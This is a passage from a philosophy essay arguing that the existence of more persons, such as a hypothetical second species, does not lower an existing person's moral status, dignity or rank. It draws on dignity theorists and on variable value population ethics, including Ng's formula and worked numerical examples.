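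A cruder view is that people have whatever status others actually grant them. On this view, people in a crowded world would have lower status if they cared less about one another. But the view also implies that whole societies that denied full status to women, foreigners and racial minorities were right about who had it. Even if the view were correct, new persons would lower the nurse's status only if people responded by caring less about her, and people could decide not to.

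### The survivors of a catastrophe

If a rise in numbers lowers status, a fall should raise it. Suppose a plague kills all but ten thousand of the world's eight billion people. On the simplest version of the status reading, status is inversely proportional to the number of persons, so each survivor would have 800,000 times her earlier status. If a gunman then killed the survivors one by one, each murder would be worse than the last, because each death would raise the status of everyone still alive.

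Many people would agree that it is especially important to protect survivors, but this doesn't show that their moral status has changed, because strong reasons to protect someone can have other sources. Survivors may be needed to continue the species, as the last two humans would be. They also need one another, particularly if only one of them is a doctor.

A smaller case removes these other sources. Suppose that only two people survive, the nurse in Porto and a retired bus driver in Chile. Both are too old to have children, and neither knows the other exists. One night the bus driver dies in his sleep. The inverse version implies that killing the nurse would be twice as serious a wrong the next morning, although her capacities and plans have not changed and she had no companions before his death either.

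The world had about a billion people in the early nineteenth century, so on the inverse version a murder committed then was about eight times as serious as a similar murder today. A defender can point out that everyone alive at the same time would still have equal status, but that doesn't make it any easier to believe that murder has become less serious since then.

The inverse version has a worse problem if the universe contains infinitely many persons, because it then gives all of them a status of zero. Its defender could count only persons on Earth, but then a second species on another planet would no longer lower anyone's status.

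### Could the effect be small or limited?

The defender could reject the inverse version and say that population growth lowers status too little for anyone to notice. Suppose each doubling of the population lowers everyone's status by one per cent. Growth from one billion to eight billion is three doublings, so it would have lowered each person's status by about 3 per cent. The ten thousand survivors of the plague would gain about 22 per cent, which is less absurd than a factor of 800,000. But the bus driver's death would still make killing the nurse one per cent worse, and there is no more reason to believe this than to believe that it would make killing the nurse twice as bad.

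An effect this small is also a very weak objection to creating people. With eight billion people alive, one birth would lower each person's status by about two parts in a trillion. These losses would add up to about 1.5 per cent of one person's status. Even on the inverse version, the total loss from a birth only equals the newcomer's own status. (With n people, each has a status of 1/n. One more person reduces this to 1/(n + 1), and the n losses add up to 1/(n + 1).) Perhaps it makes no sense to add up status in this way, but then the defender can object only to each person's loss of two parts in a trillion, which is tiny.

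Another option is that additional people lower everyone's status only once the population passes a threshold, perhaps ten billion. A plague that struck a population of eight billion would then not change the survivors' status. But a plague that reduced the population from twelve billion to eleven billion would still raise it, so the problem remains for populations above the threshold.

It is also unclear why there should be a threshold at ten billion or anywhere else. People make a similar complaint about threshold conceptions of capacities, on which a being that can just barely make value judgments may have a much higher status than one that only has preferences. Defenders can answer that if a capacity is important, a being that has it even to a small degree has achieved something important. That answer doesn't work for a population threshold, because nothing happens to the nurse when someone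 in another country becomes the first person above ten billion.

The defender could put the threshold at the other end, so that status falls as numbers rise until it reaches a floor. If the floor is the full moral status that people have now, humanity reached it long ago, and adding new persons doesn't lower anyone's status. The defender can then still hold that numbers matter, but this no longer supports an objection to creating more people.

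They could also say that births lower status and deaths don't restore it. The survivors would then keep the status they had before the plague. But status would depend on how many persons had ever lived, so it would keep falling as long as people had children, even while the population shrank. A murder in ancient Rome would also have been a more serious wrong than the same murder there today.

Finally, the defender could say that nobody notices the effect because everyone's status falls together. If the status of all persons halves, the right choice between saving the nurse and saving two strangers stays the same. The fall would show only when persons are weighed against something else. A factory owner could justify spending less on a guard for a dangerous machine, and a researcher couldn't justify killing as many rabbits to save a patient. The defender may not want these results either, and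 could avoid them by saying that the importance of money, rabbits and everything else falls at the same rate. But then the right choice is the same in every case, and others owe the nurse exactly what they owed her before, so her moral status hasn't fallen.

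## Dignity as distinction and dignity as rank

Even if the discovery of a second species does not change the nurse's moral status, she may feel that she has lost something. Until then, she belonged to the only species known to write laws, tell jokes or wonder why it exists. On the rank reading of the scarcity objection, new bearers of moral status take this distinction from existing ones. The loss is at least real, since humans are no longer unmatched once another species matches them. Some philosophers have made being unmatched part of human dignity.

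### The stature of the species

The political theorist George Kateb makes the strongest case for this in *Human Dignity* (2011). He divides dignity into the equal status of individuals in relation to one another and the superior stature of the human species over every other species. He defends the second part without appealing to religion. He argues that language lets humans create an artificial world alongside the natural one, and makes them free and unpredictable in a way that no other animal is. He concludes that humans are only partly natural, and that humanity is the highest species "just by being the only partly non-natural species".

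The word "only" brings Kateb close to the scarcity objection. If another species also had language and freedom, humanity would not be the only partly non-natural species, so it could not be the highest species on that basis.

Humans would also share the role that Kateb gives them, the stewardship of nature. Stewards preserve what they can on earth, learn the truth about the universe and admire it. Without any mind to know it, he thinks, the universe might as well not exist. He says his idea of stewardship is tenable if we assume, for the time being, that the human mind is the only one in the universe or that other minds are inaccessible to ours. If there were astronomers on another planet, the universe would still have admirers after humans died out. So stewardship is a fairly good candidate for a purpose that other persons could serve in our place. But the role isn't limited to a fixed number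 of stewards, since a second species could study and admire the same galaxies without leaving less for humans.

Kateb's description of humanity would also still be true after the discovery. He calls humanity "the highest species on earth—so far", in a passage quoted by Doomen (2012) in a review of the book, and the eight billion newcomers live on another planet. The description would become false only if some of them settled on Earth. It would be very strange if their arrival here weakened the nurse's rights.

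One sentence of Kateb's does seem to tie the treatment of individuals to the stature of the species. He writes that every member of humanity deserves treatment "consonant with the high worth of the species" (quoted in Debes 2011, another review of the book). A defender of the scarcity objection could argue that if new equals lower the worth of the species, they might also lower the standard of treatment that each member deserves.

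But a species can have high worth without having the highest. If surveyors found a second mountain exactly as tall as Everest, Everest would no longer hold the record alone, but it would be just as tall. Humans would keep the language, freedom and inventiveness that Kateb admires in them. He also thinks that each individual is unique. "I am what no one else is," he writes in another passage that Doomen quotes, adding that this doesn't make him superior to anyone. The nurse would still be unique in this sense. So even on Kateb's view, the species could lose its unmatched stature while each person kept her equal status.

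Doomen objects that a species doesn't deserve to be placed above others merely because it is unique. That seems right, since the platypus is unique too. Kateb can reply that humans are unique in a valuable and commendable way. But then something other than uniqueness must explain that value, and the obvious candidates are abilities that humans would still have if other beings had them too.

### What Rolston learns from animals

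The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston also looks for human dignity in what sets humans apart. His essay in the President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Dignity and Bioethics* (2008) draws on research into animal minds. Chimpanzees copy one another, but he finds little evidence that they deliberately teach. Adult meerkats cripple prey so that their young can practise hunting, and they adjust this to each pup's skill, but they need not pass on ideas to do so. Human pupils learn ideas from their teachers, improve them and pass them on, so human culture accumulates. Rolston adds that people can combine words into an unlimited number of sentences, choose their own goals and feel ashamed of falling short of them.

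Further research could show that Rolston underestimated some animals. He considers this when he discusses Mark Twain's remark that man is the only animal that blushes, or needs to. He writes that if we discovered that animals can blush, we might have to revise our beliefs about their dignity, but he doesn't suggest that we would have to think less of our own.

Comparing humans with animals helps Rolston find out what gives humans dignity, much as comparing patients with and without a working thyroid helps a doctor find out what the gland does. If the doctor later learned that lizards have thyroids too, she wouldn't conclude that the gland does less for her patients. Rolston also places a person's dignity in an individual self with its own name and history. He says someone who has "lost his dignity" through his behaviour still has it as a "native entitlement". There is no obvious reason he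 should lose that entitlement because someone on another planet has it too.

### A value humans have and a value only humans have

In a passage from *Dignity's Gauntlet* quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity*, Debes (2009) explains why human dignity need not be threatened if other beings turn out to be our equals. He holds that an account of dignity must identify a distinctive value that humans have, but not necessarily one that only humans have. If rationality turned out to be the best basis for dignity, he argues, we wouldn't want to give it up simply because chimpanzees and whales were rational, or because Martians had been trying to communicate with us for millennia.

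Debes thinks that dignity differs from other values because nobody earns it, because it is in some sense incommensurable with them, and because it marks out whatever has it for protection when people decide what to do. None of these differences depends on how many beings have dignity. Similarly, saffron would taste just as distinctive if farmers planted twice as much of it, because its taste would still differ from other tastes in the same way.

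The philosopher Adam Etinson looks for what is distinctive about dignity by examining the wrongs that violate it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a slap in the face is an affront but not necessarily a violation of human dignity. Slavery and torture are clearer violations, and they would still violate dignity if there were twice as many persons.

In *Inclusive Dignity*, Gilabert imagines discovering that an animal has the feature we thought gave humans their dignity. On what he calls an exclusionary view, we should conclude that the feature doesn't give anyone dignity, because animals surely have none. On an inclusive view, which he prefers, we should conclude that the animal has dignity too. He compares this reasoning with Condorcet's argument, during the French Revolution, that women should take part in politics because they can reason about public matters as men can.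 Gilabert suggests that if sociability gives prisoners a right against solitary confinement, we should also consider whether it is wrong to keep social animals alone in zoos and pens.

The exclusionary view is even less plausible if humans meet the second species of persons. By stipulation, that species shares every capacity that could bear on how one ought to treat humans. If a shared feature could not be a basis for dignity, none of these capacities could be. Defenders of the view would then have to say either that humans never had dignity or that human dignity rests on something irrelevant to how one ought to treat humans. It is much more sensible to say that there are now two species with dignity.

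### Must humans stand above animals?

Kymlicka (2018), in *Human rights without human supremacism*, argues that theorists should not base human rights on the superiority of humans. He says that early defenders of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights based them on this superiority, but later ones appealed to the vulnerability humans share with animals. More recently, some theorists have returned to the older approach. In a lecture of the same title, Kymlicka observes that recent writers on human dignity may be vague in other ways, but all insist that people must not treat humans as they treat animals.

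According to the criticism Gilabert describes, belief in human superiority is bad for animals because it helps people ignore animals' rights, for instance in factory farming and medical experiments. Kymlicka thinks it is bad for humans too. He cites psychological research finding that disregard for animals goes together with, and partly causes, disregard for vulnerable groups of people, as in sexism and racism. He also points out that many infants, elderly people and people with cognitive disabilities lack the language or moral autonomy that is supposed to make humans superior, so an account of rights based on those abilities leaves their rights "hanging by a thread". Kymlicka prefers accounts based on basic interests, such as security and subsistence, and on common threats to them.

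Kateb can answer part of the charge about animals. He treats dignity as an existential value, not a moral one, so he can think little of the stature of pigs and still object to the pain that factory farming causes them. It is less clear how much weight he gives that pain. Debes quotes his view that the heart of morality is "concern for human suffering", which leaves animals out, but Doomen notes that Kateb doesn't ignore their suffering and speaks of animal rights by analogy with human rights. Kateb also ties humans' superior stature to the demanding task of caring for nature, which he thinks keeps a high opinion of the species from turning into self-worship.

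The psychological research doesn't refute Kateb either, because a belief can be true even if it makes people behave worse. Kymlicka can reply that he is asking what defenders of human rights should appeal to, and that the effects of their appeals matter. Those effects are a good reason to avoid slogans about human superiority, but they don't show that humans and animals are equals.

Kateb has more trouble with people who lack the capacities he celebrates. He insists that severely disabled people "remain human beings in the most important respect", but Doomen complains that he never satisfactorily explains what that respect is. He could appeal to what is normal for the species, but then he would face McMahan's superchimp objection to such accounts. A reviewer in Commonweal raises the opposite worry. If dignity comes from the capacity for self-reflective thought and agency, it seems that people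 who are especially good at these should have more dignity than the rest of us.

Gilabert accepts that human supremacism has these bad effects but thinks theorists can drop it and keep dignity. They need dignity, or something like it, because basic interests alone don't explain which interests give people rights, and a person may have a strong interest in something that nobody owes her. On Gilabert's view, she has rights because she has certain valuable features, whether or not other creatures have them too.

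Even if Kateb were right and Kymlicka wrong, this would give little support to the scarcity objection. They disagree about whether humans rank above animals. If humans do, the newcomers do too, and the nurse still ranks as far above a mouse as before.

### If everyone has a high rank

In the eighteenth century, "dignity" usually meant something that only some people had. Samuel Johnson's dictionary of 1755 defined it as a "rank of elevation". The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron holds that modern human dignity is this kind of rank extended to everyone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his account, people of lower rank gained the rights of their superiors by reinterpreting those rights as human rights. He thinks dignity belongs primarily in law, where rights define what it means to have such a high rank.

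One might doubt that a rank can still be high when everybody has it. The economist Fred Hirsch made a similar point about consumer goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), where he introduced the idea of a positional good, whose worth to its holder depends on how few others have it. In his best-known illustration, one spectator at a parade can see better by standing on tiptoe, but if everyone does it, nobody sees better.

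Gilabert argues that high rank, in the comparative sense, is a positional good of this kind. All humans can have it only if they outrank some other group. He thinks this makes it tempting to use animals as the lower group, and he regrets that Waldron seems to do so. Waldron believes in what he calls "distinctive equality", the view that humans are equals on a basis that sets them apart from animals. But he admits that humans could be equals without it.

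Doomen raises a similar objection to Kateb. He says dignity seems to be an honour, not a description. We honour athletes for feats that ordinary people don't perform, and the honour would mean nothing without that contrast. He concludes that if every human automatically qualifies for dignity, the word is empty.

The worry is correct about precedence over others, but not about the rights attached to a rank, which everyone can hold. Suppose a baron has a right not to be flogged and also goes in to dinner before any commoner. A new law that makes everybody a baron can protect everyone from flogging without weakening the original baron's protection, but it can't let everyone go in to dinner first.

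Doomen's athletes are honoured for coming first, so their honour is a form of precedence. A right, however, doesn't need a lower class to give it meaning, because people can be entitled to live differently from how they actually live. Waldron makes the related point that the law may recognise someone as a free man even while others hold him as a slave. If all humans have a right not to be slaves, the slaveholder must release him, even though nobody has a lower legal status than his.

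Suppose a disaster killed every other animal on Earth. If human dignity depended on outranking other living animals, it would disappear too. But it would be absurd to think that it would then be acceptable for governments to flog people. Someone who thinks dignity requires a lower group might reply that a contrast with extinct or imaginary animals is enough. In that case, though, human rank doesn't depend on which other beings exist, so the arrival of equals can't threaten it.

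According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Dignity*, international law usually treats dignity as something that every person has, that nobody can lose or has to do anything to keep, and that takes priority in disputes about what to do. Because it takes priority over other considerations, not over other people, it is like the baron's protection from flogging rather than his precedence at dinner.

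If dignity consists of rights, then, the nurse loses nothing when others become her equals. She still has her right not to be tortured, and eight billion more persons now have a duty not to torture her. Some of the baron's rights could become less useful if everyone had them. For example, if everyone could hunt in the same forest, there would soon be no deer left. But that is a loss of share, and it would be the same if wolves ate the deer. A right against torture can't be lost this way, because having it doesn't use anything up.

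If dignity includes precedence, humans lose a little, because they used to hold first place alone among known species and now share it. At the Tokyo Olympics, the high jumpers Mutaz Essa Barshim and Gianmarco Tamberi both cleared 2.37 metres and agreed to share the gold medal. The tie did not make either man's jump any lower. The nurse personally loses even less than a high jumper would, because she never had precedence over another person.

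Barshim might have preferred to win alone, but he would have had no complaint against Tamberi for jumping just as high. A defender of the scarcity objection needs to explain why humans would have a better complaint against the newcomers. If humans had a claim to be the only persons, the newcomers would presumably have the same claim, since they too had known of no other persons. Each species would then wrong the other merely by existing. More plausibly, neither had such a claim.

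The loss may still matter to some people. A person might have built much of her outlook around the idea that only humans can understand the universe, and she might grieve on learning otherwise. Her grief would be a reason to break the news gently. It could even be a small reason against creating new persons, since doing so would upset her, but it wouldn't be evidence that she had become less valuable.

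### Feeling less special

Experimental evidence suggests that people dislike threats to human distinctiveness. In two studies reported in *Blurring Human–Machine Distinctions* (2016), Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten showed people pictures of mechanical robots, two-legged humanoid robots and androids that looked almost exactly like humans. People worried most about the damage androids might do to humans, and least about the damage from mechanical robots. The second study linked this worry to the feeling that androids blur the line between humans and machines.

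If this feeling reflected a real loss of worth, it should depend on whether the robots had the capacities that matter. But in the first study, it depended on how human the robots looked, not on how much of a mind people thought they had. Waxworks also look human, so it would be hard to treat this as evidence that robots lower human worth without concluding the same about waxworks.

People may also change their view of what makes humans special. Santoro and Monin (2023), in *The AI Effect*, found that people who had read about advances in artificial intelligence rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human. Someone who held the exclusionary view that Gilabert criticises would have reason to make a similar change. A chess player who lost to a computer might decide that chess was never what made humans special and that a sense of humour was, but he would have to choose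 another attribute if computers became funny.

Such a change of mind needn't be defensive. The chess player may have valued chess because he thought playing it well required deep understanding, and the computer may have given him good reason to doubt this. In that case, he has learned something about chess. If he was right to value his own understanding, a machine that also understood things would give him no reason to value it less.

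We should also expect people to feel threatened when they lose an advantage they had no right to keep. When the law protects commoners from flogging, the baron may feel that his own protection means less. He is still as safe from flogging as he was before, and has lost only the knowledge that other people can be flogged.

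## Is each additional life worth less?

Even if newcomers leave the nurse's rights and rank unchanged, their lives might add less good to the world than earlier lives did. This is the contribution reading of the scarcity objection. Several philosophers and economists have taken it seriously in population ethics, which asks how to compare possible worlds with different numbers of people.

To make such comparisons, population ethicists give each life a number for its welfare, meaning how well it goes for the person who lives it. A life at zero is neither good nor bad for that person. Suppose that a life at 10 is very good, a life at 1 is barely worth living, and a life at −10 is full of suffering.

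### Between the total and the average

On the total view, one world is better than another if its total welfare is greater. A life at welfare level 10 then adds 10, whether it is the first or the eight-billionth, so the contribution reading is false. But the total view implies what Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. Ten billion people at level 10 have a total welfare of 100 billion, so a world of 101 billion people at level 1 would be better, although their lives would be barely worth living. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) recalls his earlier suggestion that the only good things in such lives might be muzak and potatoes.

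On the average view, one world is better than another if its average welfare is higher. This avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but it has strange implications when there are few people. Sider (1991) retells Parfit's example of Adam and Eve in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?* They are alone in the world, each with a welfare of 100, and could create a hundred people with a welfare of 99 at no cost to themselves. The average would drop from 100 to about 99, so the average view implies that they shouldn't, even though all of the new people would have wonderful lives.

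The total view seems to go wrong when populations are large, and the average view when they are small. Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, therefore looked for principles between the two. He starts from the thought that population growth has more value when there are few people than when there are many, even apart from its effects on existing people. The resulting variable value views rank worlds roughly as the total view does when populations are small, and roughly as the average view does when they are large.

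As Sider describes it, Hurka supports this with an analogy to endangered species. People make great efforts to save the last few members of a species simply because there are so few, and perhaps the same is true of human beings. But as with the last pair of rhinos, the efforts may be mainly for the sake of the species. James argues in *Rarity and Endangerment* that an animal's value as a means to preserving its species tends to grow exponentially as the species gets rarer. We can conclude little from this about whether one more human life adds less when the species is in no danger.

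### Ng's formula

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng turned the idea into a formula. Ng (1989), in *What should we do about future generations?*, called it Theory X′, after "Theory X", Parfit's name for the correct theory that nobody has yet found. In its usual form, the value of a world with n people is:

value = average welfare × (1 + k + k² + … + k^(n−1)), where 0 < k < 1

If k were 1, the bracket would equal n, and multiplying it by the average would give the total. Because k is smaller than 1, each additional person adds a smaller term to the bracket than the previous person did. The closer k is to 1, the more slowly the terms shrink.

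Suppose k is 0.9 and everyone has a welfare level of 10. With ten people, the bracket adds up to about 6.51, so the world has a value of about 65.1. With eleven, it adds up to about 6.86, and the value is about 68.6. The eleventh person adds about 3.5 while the first added 10, although their lives are equally good for them.

| Number of people, all at 10 | Value of the world | Added by the last person | Added by a one-unit gain to one person |
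|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 9.0 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 65.1 | 3.9 | 0.65 |
| 11 | 68.6 | 3.5 | 0.62 |
| 100 | just under 100 | 0.0003 | 0.10 |

The bracket stays below 10 however many people there are, so a world of people with lives at 1 is always worth less than 10. A world of ten people with lives at 10 is already worth much more than that, so the formula avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

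Ng himself doesn't think Theory X′ is the right answer. He finds the Repugnant Conclusion compelling and accepts the total view for impartial comparisons, though he thinks people may trade off the good of future generations against their own interests.

### What happens to the people who already exist

Ng's formula multiplies the bracket by average welfare, and a one-unit gain raises the average by the same amount whoever gets it. So everyone's welfare still counts equally. If the nurse would gain two units from an operation and a stranger would gain one, operating on the nurse does twice as much good as operating on the stranger, whether there are ten people or a hundred.

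The last column of the table is less reassuring, because it shows that adding an eleventh person slightly reduces how much each existing person's welfare contributes to the value of the world. A one-unit gain to one of the original ten adds 0.65 when there are ten people, but only 0.62 when there are eleven.

This matters only when welfare competes with something the formula leaves out. Suppose the only people who will ever exist are ten villagers, who can either treat one villager's bad knee, which would give her one unit of welfare, or repair a fresco that is valuable for its own sake, which would add 0.63 units of value. Treating the knee would do more good, but if there were eleven villagers, repairing the fresco would do more.

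On Ng's theory, an existing person counts for less in one respect because somebody else exists. It doesn't follow that she has lost any moral status. The village still may not break her good knee to get at the fresco, because Ng's formula only ranks worlds, and a ranking of worlds doesn't settle what people may do to one another. Many philosophers think it is wrong to kill one innocent person even when the result would be better overall. They could accept Ng's ranking and still hold that the right against being killed is as strong in a city as in a village.

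Act utilitarians can't make this distinction so easily, because they hold that people ought always to bring about the best world they can. For them, the ranking determines which acts are right. If they also accept Ng's formula and believe that frescoes have value of their own, they must admit that harming the villager to save the fresco could be wrong in a village of ten and right in a village of eleven. This is the best starting point for defending the scarcity objection. But most people who worry about human dignity are not act utilitarians, and act utilitarians who think that only welfare matters don't believe that frescoes have value of their own.

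With k at 0.9, the effect also soon becomes hard to believe. The bracket is almost exactly 10 once there are a hundred people, so after that a one-unit gain to one person adds about 10 divided by the number of people. In a town of ten thousand, relieving six hundred people of one unit of suffering each would add about 0.6, and the fresco would still count for more. A defender could say that frescoes also lose value as the population grows, or choose a k much closer to 1. Either change would also shrink the loss on which the scarcity objection depends.

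The newcomer's welfare adds more weight than the others lose. If each of ten people gains one unit, the world improves by 6.5, and if each of eleven does, it improves by 6.9. People as a group therefore count for more against frescoes when there are more of them.

These views usually count everyone who ever lives, so the weight of the nurse's welfare doesn't drop when a baby is born or rise when the retired bus driver dies. This avoids the odd results about survivors that the status reading produced, but it also makes long-dead people relevant to what is good now.

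### The hermit and the Egyptians

Under Ng's formula, adding another life at 10 to a world of lives at 10 still improves it. But adding a life below the average also lowers the average. If there are ten people at 10, an eleventh makes the world worse if her life is below about 4.4. With a hundred people at 10, that threshold rises to about 9.997. A life at 5 would therefore improve the smaller world and worsen the larger one, even if it harmed nobody. This comes closer to the scarcity objection's conclusion, since the larger population turns a reason for creating someone into a reason against it.

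This is also the point that critics attack. James Hudson argued in *The diminishing marginal value of happy people* (1987) that compromises of this kind are no improvement on the total and average views. In Sider's presentation of Hudson's argument, someone can create a hermit who will have a life worth living and never meet anyone, and whether doing so is good should not depend on facts about the ancient Egyptians.

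On Ng's formula, whether creating someone makes the world better can depend on how many people lived long ago and how good their lives were. Suppose a hermit would have a welfare of 5 and ten other people have a welfare of 10. If nobody else ever lives, creating the hermit raises the value of the world by about 0.37. If ninety Egyptians also lived long ago with a welfare of 10, creating him lowers it by about 0.49. If the Egyptians had a welfare of only 1, creating him raises it by about 0.31.

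A defender might ignore the past and apply the formula only to those whom our choices can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, object that this abandons the appealing idea that we should make the world as a whole better, not just the part in our future. Among other objections, they add that people who share all the same values can end up working against each other.

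Their example uses the average view. Anna chooses first, between creating one person at 0, who will die before Ben's turn, and one person at −1, who will live past it. Ben then chooses between creating three people at 5 and one person at 6. If Anna creates the person at 0, Ben leaves that person out of his average because they are already dead, and he creates the single person at 6. If she creates the person at −1, Ben has to include that person, so he creates the three people at 5, for an average of 3.5 rather than 2.5. From Anna's position, the first sequence averages 3 and the second 3.5, so she deliberately creates the worse life. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, but Anna can't rely on Ben to choose that.

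Sider shows that a compromise can avoid the original hermit case without ignoring anyone. His view, geometrism, ranks everyone with a good life from the best off to the worst off. The first person's welfare counts in full, the second's is multiplied by k, the third's by k² and so on. (Sider divides by powers of a number r greater than 1, which is equivalent if k is 1/r.) Geometrism ranks people with bad lives separately, starting with the worst off. When everyone has an equally good life, it gives the same values as Ng's formula.

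If a hermit with a good life joins the line, everyone behind him moves back one place. Each original place then has someone at least as well off as before, and there is an extra person at the end. So whatever happened in Egypt, the value of the world must go up.

But this line favours the people at the front. With k at 0.9, two people with welfare of 10 give a value of 19, while one person at 18.5 and another at 1 give 19.4, though their welfare is less equal and lower in total. Sider mentions that the view has extreme results for distributive justice, and adds that the Egyptians matter again if someone creates two hermits, since they affect how much one hermit's welfare counts compared with the other's. He wanted to show that Hudson hadn't refuted every possible compromise, and he doesn't recommend the view.

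Geometrism also fits badly with the complaint behind the scarcity objection. A newcomer makes the nurse's welfare count for less only if the newcomer is happier than she is, which moves her down the ranking. Adding eight billion slightly less happy people would not reduce the weight of her welfare at all.

### Lives of suffering

Ng's formula discounts additional miserable lives in the same way as happy ones. Ten people with a welfare of −10 each give a world a value of about −65.1, and eleven give it about −68.6. The eleventh life therefore makes the world only 3.5 worse, compared with 10 for the first. The hundred-and-first makes it worse by less than 0.0003, about as much as a trivial annoyance would in a world with one inhabitant.

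Parfit's main objection to what he calls diminishing value views is that "the badness of more such suffering would never decline." He seems right, because the hundred-and-first victim of a torturer suffers as much as the first. It would be appalling to tell her that her suffering hardly makes the world any worse because a hundred others have already suffered the same way.

A defender might discount only good lives and count bad ones in full. Parfit finds this restriction implausible, although he grants that happiness and suffering differ in some ways. It also implies that a large population can be worse than an empty world even if almost all of its lives are good. Suppose that one life in every thousand is at −10 and the rest are at 10. With k at 0.9, the good lives together can never be worth more than 100. In a population of ten thousand, the ten bad lives would cancel this out, and any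 larger population with the same proportions would be worse than an empty world. The present world presumably has more than one life of suffering in every thousand, yet few people conclude that it would have been better if nobody had ever been born.

If good and bad lives get the same treatment, the formula can favour creating people who suffer. With ten people at 10 again, adding one person at −10 lowers the world's value to about 56.1. Adding five people at 1 lowers it to about 55.6, because they pull the average down further. The formula therefore ranks the first option higher, although it creates a life of suffering and the second creates five lives worth living. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this result the Sadistic Conclusion.

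Ng's formula isn't the only one with this problem. In *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021) prove that a large class of such views must accept either the Repugnant Conclusion or the Sadistic one. Their proof assumes that adding enough people at the same welfare level eventually makes a population's original inequalities matter very little. Geometrism avoids the result because it violates this assumption. The first person in its ranking always counts in full, however many people rank after them.

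Parfit also notes that, on a diminishing value view, the value of a person's existence is not intrinsic, because it depends on how many others exist at the same level. This is not an objection for anyone who, like Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, thinks a thing's final value can depend on its relations to other things. But a defender of the contribution reading needs to apply something like the claim about rare stamps and paintings to whole lives.

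### A universe that is already crowded

If additional lives are worth less as numbers grow, the value of a new life should depend on how many lives there have already been. Tarsney and Thomas call those who exist whatever we decide the "background population". They prove that as this population grows, the implications of variable value views come ever closer to those of a critical-level view, which values each new life at its welfare minus a fixed level and adds up the results. Here the fixed level is the average welfare of the background population. When that population is large enough, the value of additional lives barely diminishes as more are added.

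For example, suppose a million beings have lived at an average welfare of 0, and k is 0.9. The bracket in Ng's formula has already reached its ceiling of 10, so only the average can still change. Adding one person with a welfare of 10 raises the average by about a hundred-thousandth and the value of the world by about 0.0001. A second such person adds only about two parts in a million less than the first.

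The actual background population is much larger. Demographers estimate that about a hundred billion humans have ever lived. Tarsney and Thomas also count animals, because their welfare matters too. They assume at least a hundred billion mammals were alive at any one time and that a tenth of them died every year. Over the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out, this comes to 660 quadrillion mammals. Adding all other vertebrates and going back 500 million years gives at least 5 × 10²⁰ animals.

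Tarsney and Thomas argue that the total would still be large if a mouse counted for less than a human. If it counted for a fiftieth as much, as Kagan has suggested, the mammals would be equivalent to about 10 quadrillion humans. Even if animals were weighted by both lifespan and number of cortical neurons, the total would be about 10 trillion, a thousand times the present human population.

If the calculation includes 660 quadrillion mammals, the last of the eight billion newcomers in the second species of persons adds almost exactly as much as the first, with a difference of about one part in forty million. Their arrival reduces the weight of the nurse's welfare by about one part in eighty million. The formula counts welfare, not reason or self-awareness, so eight billion rabbits would have had much the same effect if they counted as much per head. It therefore doesn't support a defender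 of the scarcity objection who wants to say that persons in particular are becoming too common.

They could reply that only persons should count. The value added by each further person would then fall more quickly, but they would have to explain why a mouse's pain should not count when we rank worlds by welfare. The background population could also still be enormous if there are persons on other planets. Tarsney and Thomas note that the universe is at least a hundred times larger than the part humans could ever reach, so if life is common, most of it is out of reach.

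A large background population is also awkward for variable value views, whose appeal was that they avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. If the background average is 0 and the population is large enough, adding 101 billion people at 1 is better than adding ten billion at 10, just as on the total view. If the average is 5 instead, each added life at 1 counts as a loss of 4 and each life at −10 as a loss of 15. Creating four people at 1, whose lives are barely worth living, is then worse than creating one person at −10, who suffers terribly. Tarsney and Thomas find such results nearly as counterintuitive as the original conclusions, though they don't regard them mainly as a reason to reject the views.

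The choice of k makes a great difference here, and 0.9 was only convenient for the arithmetic. In *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, Spears and Stefánsson (2024) ask how slowly value would have to diminish for such a view to be believable. They imagine a vast future full of people much better off than anyone today, and ask whether adding one happy professor from a rich country in 2023 would make human history as a whole worse. Most people will say no. But the professor would lower the average, so a variable value view can avoid implying that history would be worse only if one more life still adds a good deal of value when the population is enormous.

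Spears and Stefánsson then compare ten billion very well-off people with a larger population whose members have 1 per cent as much welfare each. On the total view, the larger population is better once it passes a trillion. On a version of Ng's view that passes the professor test, the threshold is about 1.3 trillion. Anyone who objects to the Repugnant Conclusion will find this result hardly more acceptable. They acknowledge that one way to avoid it is to cap how much a single person's welfare can add to a population's value.

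In Ng's formula, a k of about 0.9999999999996 gives the same figure of 1.3 trillion. With that k, if 120 billion people had equally good lives, one more such life would add about 95 per cent as much value as the first. The contribution reading would be true, but it would give almost no reason to worry about the next birth.

### How people value lives in large numbers

The thought Hurka starts from may come from a general difficulty in responding to large numbers. People notice when one candle becomes two, but not when a hundred become a hundred and one. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) tested whether something similar happens with human lives, an effect they called psychophysical numbing.

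In the first two studies, participants judged programmes that would save a fixed number of lives. One programme would provide clean water to Rwandan refugees, saving 4,500 people in a camp of either 11,000 or 250,000. Participants thought saving the same number of lives was significantly more beneficial when fewer people were at risk. In a third study, they said how many lives a medical treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million in funding. When the disease threatened 15,000 people, the median answer was 9,000. When it threatened 290,000, the median was 100,000, about eleven times as many.

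In *Psychic Numbing and Genocide* (2006), Paul Slovic, one of the psychologists behind these studies, observes that people who will make great efforts to rescue "the one" often become indifferent when that person is one of many. In an experiment he ran with Deborah Small and George Loewenstein, participants who had earned $5 could give some of it to Save the Children. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14. When Rokia's story came with the statistics, donations fell to $1.43, although she needed the money just as badly.

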